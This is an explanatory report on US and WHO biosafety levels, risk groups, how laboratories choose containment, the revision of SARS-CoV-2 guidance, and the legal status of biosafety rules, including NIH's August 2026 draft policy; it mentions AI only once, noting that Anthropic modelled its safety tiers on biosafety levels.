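# Safety rules and safety culture in biological laboratories, and what they imply for AI safety rules

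## What biosafety levels are and where they came from

Biosafety levels are four sets of working practices, safety equipment and building features that laboratories use to keep the microbes they study away from staff and everyone outside. They run from BSL-1, for harmless bacteria on an open bench, to BSL-4, for microbes such as Ebola virus. Two US health agencies, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), describe the levels in a joint manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (BMBL). Some European countries use the manual to fill gaps in their own guidance, and certifiers in Hong Kong check BSL-3 laboratories against it, according to Hadshar's 2023 review of biological safety standards for the consultancy Arb Research.

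A higher level gives more protection but makes the same experiment slower and more expensive, and some of the experiments it slows are for developing vaccines, treatments and diagnostic tests. This raises the question of how strict a laboratory should be, and who should decide. In 2010, the microbiologists Arturo Casadevall and David Relman described the difficulty for select agents, the pathogens and toxins on a US list that only registered laboratories may hold. A microbe for which doctors have no vaccine or drug is more likely to go on the list, and the extra rules may then delay the research that could produce one. Casadevall and Relman did not measure this delay. The benefit of strict rules is also hard to measure, and a specialist told Hadshar that there is often no good evidence that a particular standard reduces risk. The question of how strict to be now matters outside biology too,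 because the AI company Anthropic modelled the tiers of its safety policy on biosafety levels.

### What changes from one level to the next

Each level includes the precautions of the level below and adds more. There are three kinds of precautions. Practices are what people do, such as washing their hands or decontaminating waste. Safety equipment, called the primary barrier, separates the worker from the microbe. The building, called the secondary barrier, separates the laboratory from the people outside it.

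At BSL-1, a student might grow a harmless strain of *E. coli* on an ordinary bench, an example from CDC's online lesson on the levels. She wears a coat and gloves, and eye protection if the task needs it. She does not eat, drink or put on make-up in the room, handles needles carefully, and disinfects the bench and the waste from her work. The lab has a sink and surfaces that are easy to clean.

BSL-2 is for microbes that can make a worker ill, typically through a needle stick, a splash in the eye or something swallowed. One example is *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of skin infections. The laboratory limits who may enter and puts a biohazard sign on the door. Workers do any step likely to cause a splash or an aerosol (fine airborne droplets or particles) in a biosafety cabinet, a ventilated enclosure that protects the worker, the sample and the room. The building needs self-closing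 doors that lock, sinks, an eyewash station and access to an autoclave (a steam steriliser) or some other means of treating waste, according to *Biosafety Levels*, a guide from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office.

BSL-3 is for microbes that cause serious or fatal disease when inhaled, such as the bacterium that causes tuberculosis. Inhalation is hard to guard against because the worker may never notice it. Most handling of liquids that contain microbes releases some aerosol, and the smallest particles stay airborne, drift through the room and lodge in the lungs. CDC and NIH explain this in the introduction to the BMBL's fifth edition, reprinted in the University of North Carolina's *Biological Safety Manual*. They also describe a hospital laboratory where a worker mistakenly handled *Brucella melitensis*, which causes a feverish illness, on the open bench, and eight of the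 laboratory's 26 members became infected.

At BSL-3, staff open live material only inside a biosafety cabinet. They wear solid-front gowns or coveralls, two pairs of gloves where appropriate and a respirator as needed. These details come from *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2021), a guide to the current, sixth edition by ABSA International, the biosafety profession's association. According to Boston University's *Biosafety Levels*, staff must also have specific training with dangerous microbes and work under scientists competent to handle them. Two consecutive self-closing doors separate the laboratory from the corridor. The ventilation pulls air in from the corridor so that contaminated air doesn't escape through gaps around the door. Staff test the whole facility every year.

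BSL-4 covers exotic microbes that spread by aerosol in the laboratory, often kill, and have no vaccine or treatment. The usual examples are the Ebola and Marburg viruses. BSL-4 also covers close relatives of such microbes until there is enough data to place them at another level. There are two kinds of BSL-4 laboratory. In a cabinet laboratory, all the work happens inside a gas-tight box, where incoming air is filtered once and outgoing air twice. In a suit laboratory, workers wear full-body suits with their own air supply, kept at a higher pressure than the room so that a tear blows air outwards. Staff change clothes before they enter, inspect the containment and life-support systems every day, and shower on the way out. The laboratory occupies a separate building or an isolated zone within one, and has its own ventilation system. Its walls, floor and ceiling form a sealed shell, and staff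 enter through airlocks.

At BSL-1 nearly all the protection comes from workers' habits, while at BSL-4 much of it is built into the facility. Habits still matter at every level, because equipment has to be used correctly. CDC defines a biosafety cabinet as protective only when people follow the right procedures with it, and the same is true of a respirator or an airlock. Good technique and a cabinet mostly protect the person at the bench, whereas the building features protect the rest of the building and the public. A worker who skips a precaution may therefore endanger herself, other people, or both, depending on which one she skips.

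### Risk groups, and the difference between safety and security

People often confuse biosafety levels with risk groups, which rank microbes. NDSU's *Summary of Recommended Biosafety Levels for Infectious Agents* lists the NIH risk groups beside those of the World Health Organization (WHO). In the NIH version, Risk Group 1 agents do not cause disease in healthy adults. Risk Group 2 agents cause disease that is rarely serious and often preventable or treatable. Risk Group 3 agents cause serious or lethal disease for which a vaccine or treatment may exist, and Risk Group 4 agents cause serious or lethal disease for which there is usually neither. WHO gives more weight to contagion. Its Risk Group 3 pathogens do not ordinarily spread from one infected person to another, while its Risk Group 4 pathogens readily do.

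Neither set of definitions covers what a scientist plans to do with the microbe. Biosafety levels apply to the work, so a microbe's risk group and the biosafety level need not match. According to guidance from Alfaisal University, a Risk Group 2 organism is normally handled at BSL-2, but an experiment that produces concentrated aerosols of it may require BSL-3. The trade magazine Lab Manager calls the phrase "We work with a Level 3 organism" a category error, and usually a sign that somebody has skipped the risk assessment.

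In practice the two scales influence each other, and sometimes the containment advice determines the risk group, although one would expect the reverse. When NIH revised its rules in 2024, it put West Nile virus in Risk Group 2 to match the containment advice already in the BMBL, according to UMBC's *2024 Changes to the NIH Guidelines* (2024), a summary from a Maryland university. NIH also seems unsure whether risk groups are still a useful baseline, particularly for genetically modified agents. It raised the question in its *Request for Comment* (2026), which accompanied a draft biosafety policy in August. The doubt is reasonable, since a modified microbe may no longer behave like the one that experts ranked.

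Biosafety, which is protection against accidents, also differs from biosecurity, which is protection against theft and deliberate misuse. A locked door serves both, but a sign on it announcing an infectious hazard warns the cleaner and also tells a thief where to look. Similarly, other laboratories learn from published accident reports, but people who intend harm may learn from them too. The four levels grew out of concern about accidents. Security came later, and much of the US law on it followed the 2001 anthrax attacks, which killed five people. CDC and NIH gave biosecurity its own section in the BMBL's fifth edition.

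### The people involved

The bench worker handles the microbe and usually has the most to lose from an infection. Above the bench worker is the principal investigator, the scientist who leads the laboratory and holds its grants. According to the University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) for its researchers, the principal investigator is responsible for making sure the laboratory complies with the NIH rules on genetic work and for registering experiments that need review. The principal investigator is therefore responsible for safety while also depending on results for their career.

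A biosafety officer is the specialist who advises an institution's laboratories and takes part in their risk assessments. Not every institution has to have one, but since 2024 NIH has required one wherever researchers work with gene drive organisms, whose engineered genes spread through a population faster than they would by ordinary inheritance.

Institutional biosafety committees review proposed work. NIH requires each committee to have at least five members, including at least two from outside the institution who represent the local community, according to Resnik's *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. NIH policy only requires these committees to oversee genetic experiments, but most also review other dangerous work, such as the storage of deadly pathogens.

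Funders and regulators also oversee laboratories from outside the institution. Under NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, an organisation that takes NIH money for genetic research must apply NIH's safety rules to all its research of that kind, whoever pays for it. Regulators have legal powers that funders lack. In the United States, the federal health and agriculture departments regulate select agents. CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition* is advice. Its foreword says that it is not intended as a regulatory document, but recognises that some people use it as one.

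For most US work, the institution doing the research decides which biosafety level applies, within limits that its funder sets.

### From weapons laboratories to a national manual

Laboratory workers began falling ill from microbial cultures as soon as they started working with them. Robert Koch, the German physician who identified the bacteria that cause anthrax and tuberculosis, handled dangerous microbes inside a glass-paned tabletop box with two oilcloth sleeves for his arms. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* (Beeckman and Rüdelsheim, 2020) treats that box as the beginning of biological containment.

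Much of modern biosafety comes from the US Army. Arnold Wedum directed industrial health and safety at Fort Detrick, the centre of the American biological weapons programme, from 1944 to 1969. The immediate worry was the safety of the staff, who worked every day with microbes the army was studying for their ability to harm people. Wedum's group developed ways to judge the risk of a task and matched practices, equipment and building features to that risk. From 1955 the programme's safety specialists shared their findings at annual conferences. Only weapons laboratories could attend at first, but the organisers admitted health and biomedical institutes in the 1960s.

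Meanwhile two researchers, Robert Pike and Edward Sulkin, were counting infections in all kinds of laboratories. Their four studies identified 4,079 laboratory-acquired infections and 168 deaths between 1930 and 1978. The true numbers were higher, because many laboratories chose not to report cases or did not test for infections without symptoms. Nobody could calculate an infection rate, because nobody knew how many people had been at risk. Their most useful finding may have been that no accident could be identified for more than 80% of the infections reported before 1978. Often investigators knew only that the person had worked with the microbe or near someone who did. If people fell ill without a spill or a needle stick, routine work was probably exposing them and training them to avoid accidents would not be enough, which is much of the case for safety cabinets and controlled airflow.

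In 1974 CDC sorted human pathogens into four classes by how they spread and how severe a disease they caused, and introduced the idea that containment should increase with the hazard. In the same year the National Cancer Institute, a part of NIH, published standards for work with viruses that cause tumours in animals. These standards set three levels of containment and addressed a new kind of concern, a hypothetical risk. Nobody had counted cancers among laboratory workers infected with these viruses.

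Genetic engineering raised hypothetical risks on a larger scale. Soon after biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms (recombinant DNA), they agreed among themselves to pause the work until they understood its dangers. In 1975 the biochemist Paul Berg organised a meeting at Asilomar, in California, where scientists from several countries recommended resuming it gradually, with a review of the risks. NIH turned the recommendations into its Guidelines of 1976, which set out four levels of physical containment and criteria for assigning experiments to each. The Guidelines also required institutions with NIH funding to set up biosafety committees.

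Besides promoting safety, the recommendations were partly a defensive move to keep the matter out of the hands of Congress and the public, one of the organisers told Hadshar. Even so, the record gives little support to the idea that the scientists wrote themselves soft rules. The organiser said that researchers in many countries kept to the pause, which is a real sacrifice in a competitive field. NIH then relaxed the Guidelines in stages, as planned, as the research proved less risky than people had feared. The defensive motive does help explain why review went to committees inside the institutions, under a funding agency, rather than to a separate regulator.

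By 1979 CDC and NIH shared a four-level framework. WHO's *Laboratory Biosafety Manual*, published in 1983, set detailed requirements for BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories, pathogen transport and waste disposal. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*, a review of certification schemes, presents the manual as an attempt at standardisation, prompted by concern that laboratories in different countries were working to different rules or to none.

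The first edition of the BMBL followed in 1984 and returned the focus to protecting laboratory workers from infection. According to *Arthropod Containment Guidelines, Version 3.2*, a later manual for laboratories that keep insects, CDC and NIH published it in response to surveys of laboratory infections. They kept the rising containment levels of the 1970s and added summary statements on microbes that had infected laboratory staff, each with a recommended level. They meant the BMBL as a voluntary code that laboratories would adopt for their own protection. The statements could not cover every microbe or experiment. In the fifth edition, CDC and NIH warn readers not to assume that a pathogen is safe at BSL-1 because it has no statement, and they advise laboratory directors to make their own assessment before starting work with an unfamiliar agent, even where a statement exists.

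## How the containment level for an experiment is chosen

Since no list of microbes can cover every experiment, US laboratories have to work out the right level themselves. In the foreword to the BMBL's sixth edition, CDC calls "protocol-driven risk assessment" the manual's core principle. This means a laboratory should assess each planned task as well as the microbe.

The sixth edition divides the assessment into six steps. The laboratory identifies the hazards of the microbe, then those of the procedure. It chooses a biosafety level and any extra precautions, and asks a biosafety professional or committee to review the choice. It then checks that its staff have the skills for the work, and revisits the assessment from time to time. According to the University of Utah's *How to Conduct a Biological Risk Assessment*, the principal investigator identifies the hazards, assesses the risks and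 sets the precautions. The assessment then becomes a key part of the application to the institutional biosafety committee.

Risk in these assessments has two parts, likelihood and consequence. WHO defines likelihood as the potential for an exposure or a release outside the laboratory, and consequence as the severity of the outcome, which can range from an infection without symptoms to disease spreading through the surrounding community. Assessors rarely have figures for either, so they have to rely on judgement.

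In 2020, for example, laboratories had to assess SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, quickly and with little information. The US agencies have since changed their advice.

### Hazards of the microbe and the procedure

The investigator first considers the microbe on its own. Stony Brook University, which sets out the six steps for its researchers, tells them to start with the risk group, then consider how the microbe spreads, how much of it causes an infection, which species it infects and what is known about its genetics. For many pathogens, they can also read the BMBL's recommendations in the CDC/NIH *Agent Summary Statements*. A level that suits a small sample may not suit a large or concentrated one, or a strain that has become more virulent or drug-resistant.

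In early 2020, much of this information did not exist for SARS-CoV-2. In May, CDC recommended BSL-3 in interim guidelines. NIH's *Biosafety Considerations for Research Involving SARS-CoV-2* attributes this recommendation to the outbreak, the virus's unknown properties and the data available at the time. NIH then issued guidance to match CDC's assessment and told committees to start from Risk Group 3. This caution fits an earlier edition of the BMBL, in which CDC/NIH suggest considering additional safeguards when there is too little information to judge the risk clearly.

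Even this first step involved judgement. The NIH list puts two coronaviruses, the first SARS virus and the MERS virus, in Risk Group 3 and all others in Risk Group 2. Read literally, the list put SARS-CoV-2 in Risk Group 2 from the start. In 2020, however, NIH relied on the definitions of the risk groups instead, and decided that the virus best fitted the description of a Risk Group 3 agent. NIH now follows the literal reading, which places the virus in Risk Group 2.

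In the second step, the investigator looks for tasks that could expose someone, mainly those that produce aerosols or involve needles, animals or large volumes of the microbe. Many of these tasks are routine. CDC's *Laboratory Biosafety Guidelines for working with SARS-CoV-2* (2024) lists pipetting, mixing and opening a container of infectious material among the tasks that have released infectious droplets.

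Laboratories handled SARS-CoV-2 at different levels mostly because they were carrying out different procedures. CDC's *Interim Laboratory Biosafety Guidelines for Handling and Processing Specimens* (2020) recommended BSL-3 for growing the virus from a sample and for the first studies of what grew. Growing a virus multiplies it, so one accident can expose a worker to far more of it than a patient's swab contains. The guidelines allowed routine testing of patient samples at BSL-2. These samples hold less virus, and several of the tasks on CDC's list use inactivated virus. CDC's earlier *Laboratory Biosafety Guidelines for Handling and Processing Specimens Associated with SARS-CoV* had also set a precedent by recommending BSL-2 practices in a biosafety cabinet for tests on stool and respiratory samples that might contain the first SARS virus.

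Some researchers could avoid using the dangerous virus. To test whether antibodies stop SARS-CoV-2 from entering cells, they used a pseudovirus, a disabled virus of another kind that carries the SARS-CoV-2 surface protein. A pseudovirus can enter a cell but cannot make infectious copies of itself, so an accident should not start a chain of infections. Laboratories generally used pseudoviruses at BSL-2, while growing the real virus required BSL-3. The NIH rules allow for this difference, because experiments with only part of a microbe's genome may fall under different sections from experiments with the whole microbe. However, researchers cannot use a pseudovirus to study what the real virus does after it enters a cell.

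Genetic changes can also make the rules stricter. In November 2021, the CDC added to the select agent list any SARS-CoV-2 that scientists had deliberately altered to carry virulence factors from the first SARS virus. The agency judged that such a hybrid could pose a severe threat to public health.

These first two steps assume that people know which microbe they have, but staff in a hospital laboratory often don't. A worker who wrongly thinks she has a harmless microbe may be in danger even if she follows every rule for that microbe. For anthrax, CDC and NIH recommend BSL-2 for the first culture from a patient's sample and BSL-3 practices as soon as someone suspects what it is. For *Brucella*, the bacterium in the hospital accident described earlier, they recommend BSL-3 for all work with cultures of the disease-causing species. They attribute many laboratory infections to people who mishandled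 or misidentified the organism, and warn that automated identification systems can also misidentify it.

### Choosing the level and checking the choice

In the third step, the investigator chooses a biosafety level based on the hazards. This is usually the level with the same number as the risk group, but there is no formula. In its 2020 guidance, CDC told laboratories that the assessment depended on the procedures, the hazards, the competence of the staff, the equipment and building, and "the resources available". The current version leaves out resources. Including them was realistic in an emergency, when a laboratory could use only the rooms it had, but it also gave a laboratory without a BSL-3 room a reason to conclude that BSL-2 was enough.

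The containment level can also depend on what a researcher plans to do with a specimen. The Medical University of South Carolina's *SARS-CoV-2 (COVID-19) Research Laboratory Biosafety Guidelines* assigned BSL-3 to the storage of patient specimens, and to laboratory work with them, if the researcher intended to grow or use live virus.

The fourth step is review by a biosafety professional, another expert or the institutional biosafety committee. Stony Brook strongly recommends this review and notes that regulators or funders may require it. The reviewers can ask for more precautions than the investigator proposed. For SARS-CoV-2, NIH suggests that a committee might require researchers to use fewer sharp instruments, avoid producing aerosols or wear respirators. Columbia University's committee treated CDC's COVID-19 advice as a minimum.

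Review helps because the committee's members do not depend on the experiment going ahead. Under the draft policy that NIH published in August 2026, the committee would have to make its own risk assessment, and members could not take part in decisions on projects they were involved in. But the committee still learns about the work mainly from the person who wants to do it. If the investigator forgets to mention a hazardous task, the reviewers may not think to ask about it.

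In the fifth step, the laboratory director or principal investigator makes sure that staff can use the equipment, recognise hazards and respond to an emergency, because the earlier steps depend on competent work. If the staff aren't ready, the laboratory should train them or change the plan. This check has a weakness, because the investigator who judges whether the staff are ready is often also waiting for their results.

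In the sixth step, the laboratory reviews its precautions, both regularly and whenever a procedure or piece of equipment changes. ABSA International compares the six steps to the management cycle "plan, do, check, act", in which the last stage leads back to the first. New information about the microbe, of which there was a great deal for SARS-CoV-2, is another reason to repeat the steps.

### How the advice on SARS-CoV-2 changed

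CDC and NIH changed their advice on December 20, 2024, after a working group from several government agencies had reviewed the evidence. CDC withdrew its BSL-3 recommendation and now recommends at least BSL-2 for work with the virus, including growing it. NIH told committees to start from Risk Group 2. WHO's March 2024 guidance had already called for BSL-2 or higher for growing the virus, according to a summary by UASLP (2024), a Mexican university.

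NIH says the working group considered updated information about the virus, immunity in the population and the availability of vaccines and treatments. Greater immunity and better access to vaccines and treatments can lower the appropriate containment level even if the microbe stays the same. A worker who caught the original 2020 strain from a freezer today, and anyone she infected, would probably be less likely to become seriously ill than they would have been in 2020.

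The containment level can also rise. H2N2 influenza circulated among people from 1957 to 1968, and people born since then have generally not been exposed to it. NIH's draft policy would require BSL-3 with additional precautions for experiments with influenza viruses that contain H2N2 genes.

CDC warns laboratories not to apply the new advice to other coronaviruses. The first SARS virus and the MERS virus remain in Risk Group 3, and anyone studying a new coronavirus from animals must assess that virus in detail.

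Universities responded to the change in different ways. Emory University's *Environmental Health and Safety Office Updates (February 2025)* announced that work with the virus would move to BSL-2. UCLA chose "BSL-2+", meaning BSL-2 with extra precautions, for all work with the virus outside living animals. For infected animals, it required animal biosafety level 2 (ABSL-2), the equivalent for animal facilities, with specified respiratory protection. The *ISMMS SARS-CoV-2 updated policy* (2025) of Mount Sinai, a New York medical school, also set BSL-2+ for cultures but kept infected animals at ABSL-3. Researchers there had to sequence their existing virus stocks to check for contamination by other microbes before taking them out of the BSL-3 laboratory. They could use stocks from commercial suppliers at BSL-2 straight away.

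Mount Sinai's sequencing rule is a good argument for local assessment, because only the institution knows what else its staff have handled in the same rooms. The different rules for infected animals are harder to interpret, because an outsider can't easily tell whether one animal facility is better equipped than another or one committee is more cautious.

### Going below the usual level

Under the current NIH rules, a committee can raise the containment level on its own authority, but only NIH can approve a level below the stated minimum. Investigators who think the standard level is too strict for an experiment usually argue that the strain can no longer reproduce or that it is attenuated, which means it has lost some or all of its ability to cause disease.

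Under NIH's draft policy, the committee's chair or the biosafety officer would have to send NIH a request to use a lower containment level for an agent in Risk Group 3 or 4, the more dangerous groups. The request would describe the microbe, the changes to it and the planned experiments. It would include the committee's risk assessment, with a proposed level for each stage of the work, and data, either published or the investigator's own, showing that the microbe had become weaker or lost a function. The committee could not approve the lower level until NIH had agreed. NIH would publish its approvals, and other institutions could then use the lower level for the same agent after their own committees reviewed it. This would save a lot of repeated work, but other institutions might also repeat any mistake in the first decision.

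The evidence used to choose a containment level has to match the people and conditions in the laboratory. Data showing that a strain is safe in one species do not establish that it is safe in another. For example, vets use *Brucella* strain RB51, a weakened strain, to vaccinate cattle, but it can make people ill. CDC and NIH report that the mishandling of a single proficiency test sample, which laboratories receive to check the quality of their work, exposed 916 laboratory workers to RB51.

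Other laboratories work at BSL-2 plus, which usually means a BSL-2 laboratory with some BSL-3 practices. In 2020 CDC recommended such an arrangement for laboratories that concentrated virus from sewage, which many public health agencies tested to track the pandemic. Staff could use a BSL-2 laboratory if air flowed through it in one direction and they worked in a biosafety cabinet, wore respirators, and put on and took off their protective clothing outside the workspace. According to ABSA International, the sixth edition of the BMBL has a similar arrangement for some strains of *Chlamydia psittaci*, a bacterium that people usually catch from birds.

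The compromise makes sense when a task is riskier than ordinary BSL-2 work but doesn't seem to justify a BSL-3 facility. But BSL-2 plus is not one of the four levels the BMBL describes. Each institution decides what to add, so two laboratories that both claim to work at BSL-2 plus may take quite different precautions. Respirators and a second pair of gloves mainly protect the worker. Unless the institution also improves the ventilation and the entrance, people outside the room get little of the extra protection that a BSL-3 facility would give them.

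### Fixed levels or case-by-case assessment

WHO went further than the US agencies in 2020, when it asked laboratories in the fourth edition of its *Laboratory biosafety manual* to match their precautions to the risk of the work, case by case. Laboratories begin with core requirements that apply to everyone and add stronger measures where a risk assessment shows they are needed. Earlier editions had classified microbes by risk group and laboratories by biosafety level. In a draft of the fourth edition, WHO explained that this had led to the misconception that a microbe's risk group directly determines the laboratory's biosafety level. The risk also depends on the procedure and on the competence of the people who carry it out.

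WHO already used this approach during the pandemic. Its *Laboratory biosafety guidance related to coronavirus disease (COVID-19)* told laboratories that tested patient samples without growing the virus to follow the core requirements and choose from a set of "heightened control measures", guided by a local risk assessment. It treated work with high concentrations of live virus separately.

The pandemic also provides the best argument for assessing procedures. If Risk Group 3 viruses had automatically required a BSL-3 laboratory, hospitals would have needed BSL-3 rooms to test their patients. Most had none, and slow testing would also have led to deaths. Setting the level by the microbe alone can also give too little protection. The bacterium that causes whooping cough is handled at BSL-2 in ordinary laboratory work, but CDC and NIH consider BSL-3 appropriate for producing it on a large scale.

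The argument for fixed levels has more to do with how people behave. A risk assessment is a judgment about whether a precaution is worth the money and time in a particular case, and the first person to make it is usually an investigator who will have to pay for the precaution and wait for it. WHO defines acceptable risk as risk that allows work to proceed, bearing in mind the expected benefit. This is a sensible definition, but an investigator with a deadline will tend to see the benefit clearly and may sincerely persuade herself that the risk is small. A rule that all work with *Brucella* cultures takes place at BSL-3 leaves much less to her judgment.

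Compliance with fixed rules is also easier to check. An inspector can find out which microbe a laboratory holds and which room its staff use. To check a case-by-case decision, she has to understand the experiment and repeat much of the reasoning. New staff can learn a fixed rule quickly, and a technician can quote it to a senior scientist who wants to skip it.

The BMBL has also moved towards judgement. A training presentation from Michigan State University says that the sixth edition removed "should" and "must" from the recommendations for the laboratory biosafety levels, and that the recommended practices may not fit an institution's "risk tolerance". The institution's tolerance may not be the right standard, because an escape could harm people who never agreed to the risk. However, ABSA International found that the editors made the language firmer in part of the section on ABSL-4, the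 strictest level for animal work, where they replaced "should" with "must" or "is".

NIH's current rules for genetic experiments combine the two approaches. They set a minimum level, which the committee may raise after an assessment but can't lower on its own. This puts the burden of proof on the person who wants fewer precautions, which seems right for microbes that could spread outside the laboratory. The case for local judgement is stronger when the work could harm only the person doing it. Both approaches depend on knowing which precautions work.

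### Evidence for particular requirements

The evidence behind the rules is weaker than their detail suggests. Stony Brook tells its researchers that people suspect aerosols of causing up to 80% of reported laboratory infections. That number is close to the share of infections that early surveys could not link to a known accident. If it comes from those surveys, people blame aerosols partly because they found no other explanation. The inference is plausible, and outbreaks such as the *Brucella* one support it, but it does not show how much protection any particular ventilation feature provides.

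BSL-3 laboratories keep the air pressure inside lower than in the corridor so that air flows inwards. Engineers can measure both the pressure difference and the speed of the incoming air. The two are related, but a tightly sealed room can have a large pressure difference and almost no air coming in, while a leaky room can have a small difference and a steady flow. When somebody opens the door, most of the pressure difference disappears, and protection then depends on how the air moves through the doorway.

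In a 2022 paper on BSL-4 laboratories, Kurth found only one evidence-based study of negative pressure and cross-contamination in BSL-3 laboratories, published by Bennett and colleagues in 2005. They concluded that the speed of the incoming air improved protection but the pressure difference had no effect. Kurth also argued that in modern BSL-4 laboratories, whose rooms are airtight, pressure differences between rooms add little safety.

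The findings suggest that an inspector who checks only the pressure gauge could pass a laboratory with poor airflow and fail one with good airflow. Neither finding implies that airflow is unimportant, and one study is a weak basis for abandoning a standard precaution. The gauge is still useful as an alarm, because a sudden change may mean that a fan has stopped. The journalist Alison Young has described repeated ventilation problems in one CDC building, including a puff of air from a laboratory that blew a passer-by's hair. The laboratory was not being used for dangerous microbes at the time, but air leaving a room designed to draw it in is a fault whichever measurement turns out to matter more.

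## Which safety rules are law, which are funding conditions and which are advice

Whether a US laboratory has to follow a containment rule depends on which microbe it holds and who pays for its research. One laboratory may be legally required to control its airflow, another may have agreed to do so as a condition of a grant, and a third may only be advised to.

### Advice, funding conditions and law

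The BMBL is a manual that CDC and NIH offer as advice, and no one inspects or fines laboratories just to enforce it. It gains force when a law or contract refers to it. For example, under the select agent regulations, laboratories should consider the BMBL when they write their safety plans, and a funder can make following it a term of a grant. A laboratory may then have to justify departing from it.

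The NIH Guidelines bind institutions that take NIH money for genetic research. Each institution's own biosafety committee, which must register with NIH, does most of the checking. If an institution breaks the rules, NIH can suspend, limit or end its funding for the project and for other genetic research there, or require NIH's approval before such work proceeds. These penalties are a serious threat to a university that depends on NIH grants, but they don't affect a company that has none. The July 2026 policy on high-risk research is also a condition of federal money, with penalties that include up to five years of ineligibility, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026).

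The NIH Guidelines cover only work that involves genetic engineering, so they don't apply when a university laboratory grows an unmodified strain of the tuberculosis bacterium.

The select agent rules are law. Part 73 of Title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations covers pathogens and toxins that threaten people, and the agriculture department has parallel rules for those that threaten animals and plants. The rules apply to anyone who holds a listed agent, including companies and government laboratories, whoever pays for the work. The holder must register, name an official responsible for compliance, keep an inventory, and write plans for safety, security and emergencies. Everyone with access to the agent must pass an FBI background check, which looks for serious criminal convictions, among other things. Federal inspectors visit before registration and periodically afterwards, and they may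 come unannounced.

A hospital laboratory that finds a select agent in a patient's sample doesn't have to register, as long as it reports the finding and promptly transfers or destroys the material. Regulators have also excluded some weakened strains from the rules.

The law originally capped civil fines for breaches at $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an organisation, and these caps now rise with inflation. Knowingly holding a select agent without registration is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. For a working laboratory, though, the more immediate danger is losing permission to work. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions*, the programme may suspend a laboratory's registration when a violation presents an imminent danger or threatens the security of the agents. The suspension covers the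 whole registered organisation, which may store its agents but not work with them. The programme revokes the registration if it decides that the organisation is unwilling or unable to meet the rules and is therefore a threat.

Even within the Federal Select Agent Program, people can find it hard to tell law from advice. The regulators issue regulations, interpretations, policy statements and guidance. The programme's *2019 SA Grams* (2019) announced a new web page to clarify which of these have legal force.

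### Laboratories that fall outside the rules

The largest gap is for privately funded laboratories that work with unlisted agents. Growing the tuberculosis bacterium normally calls for BSL-3, but it is not a select agent, so a company that takes no NIH money can grow it without registering with a federal biosafety programme or setting up a committee.

Other laws still apply to such a company. Employers must protect their staff from recognised hazards, and a federal standard covers work with human blood. Anyone who imports an infectious agent needs a CDC permit. A few cities, including Boston and Cambridge in Massachusetts, require their own permits for some laboratories. Many companies also follow the BMBL and the NIH Guidelines voluntarily. None of these rules creates a national licence to work with dangerous microbes, and the company's laboratory could exist without any federal official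 knowing about it.

In December 2022, for example, a city code enforcement officer in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running into a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. Inside she found an unlicensed laboratory belonging to a company that made medical tests, with about a thousand mice and containers labelled with the names of pathogens. CDC found no evidence of select agents there, so its main legal power over laboratories did not apply. The company was not typical and was breaking other laws, so a licensing requirement might not have made it behave better. But a requirement would have given the authorities a clear reason to close the laboratory, and suppliers could have asked to see a licence.

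Nobody knows how many private laboratories fall into this gap. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported in 2009 that no federal agency was responsible for tracking the total number of BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories. Some public laboratories are outside the NIH Guidelines too, including some members of APHL, the association of US public health laboratories, according to its notice *National Institute of Health Launches Biosafety Modernization Initiative*.

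### What the NIH draft policy would change

On August 19, 2026, NIH published a draft policy to replace its Guidelines. A comparison issued by NIH (2026) sets out the main changes.

| Subject | Current NIH Guidelines | August 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Research covered | Work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, including in plants | Biomedical laboratory research that may endanger human health and involves disease-causing microbes, genetically modified cells, viruses or organisms, toxins or prions. Modified plants drop out |
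| What the institution gives NIH | Registration of its committee, with yearly updates | A written assurance of compliance, which needs NIH's approval and lasts four years |
| Lowering containment | NIH must approve every request | NIH must approve first requests for agents in Risk Groups 3 and 4. The committee decides for Risk Group 2 and for agents that NIH has already approved at a lower level |
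| Review by one member or part of the committee | Not allowed | Allowed for listed types of lower-risk work |
| Incidents the institution must report to NIH | Significant problems, violations, accidents and illnesses within 30 days. Immediate notice of overt exposures at BSL-2, and of overt or potential exposures at BSL-3 and BSL-4 | Confirmed or possible laboratory-acquired infections, releases that could endanger the community, all incidents at BSL-3 and BSL-4, BSL-2 incidents that need treatment specific to the microbe, and compliance violations |
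| Public access to reports | On request under the Freedom of Information Act | The institution posts all reports on its website, including those it does not have to send to NIH |

The most important change is the wider scope, which would bring the university laboratory with the unmodified tuberculosis strain under NIH's rules for the first time. The policy would cover all such research at any institution that receives NIH money, even if a company or charity pays for the project. Research that another federal agency also oversees could go ahead under that agency's oversight once the agency had approved it.

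Some of the other changes would reduce committees' work. Under the draft, a single member could approve work with unmodified Risk Group 2 microbes, toxin proteins that are not select agents, or well-characterised cell lines. Even a brief review by one member would be a new requirement for unmodified microbes. For genetically modified Risk Group 1 agents, the draft would allow a lighter review than the current rules permit.

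The reporting rules would also become stricter in some ways and looser in others. If a worker at BSL-2 pricked herself with a contaminated needle and needed only first aid, her institution would no longer have to report it to NIH immediately, but it would have to publish an account. The draft template from NIH (2026) covers needle sticks, animal bites, splashes, inhaled aerosols, failed decontamination and faulty protective equipment, among other incidents. Publishing these reports would let laboratories learn from each other's accidents without filing a legal request, but it might also make workers and institutions less willing to report minor accidents.

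The policy isn't final. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* (2026), the web page that tracks it, still listed it as a draft in September, and comments were due by October 19, 2026. An earlier timetable in NIH's *Biosafety Modernization Initiative* (2026), a set of slides, scheduled the final version for autumn 2026. The rules would take effect six months after publication, so spring 2027 at the earliest.

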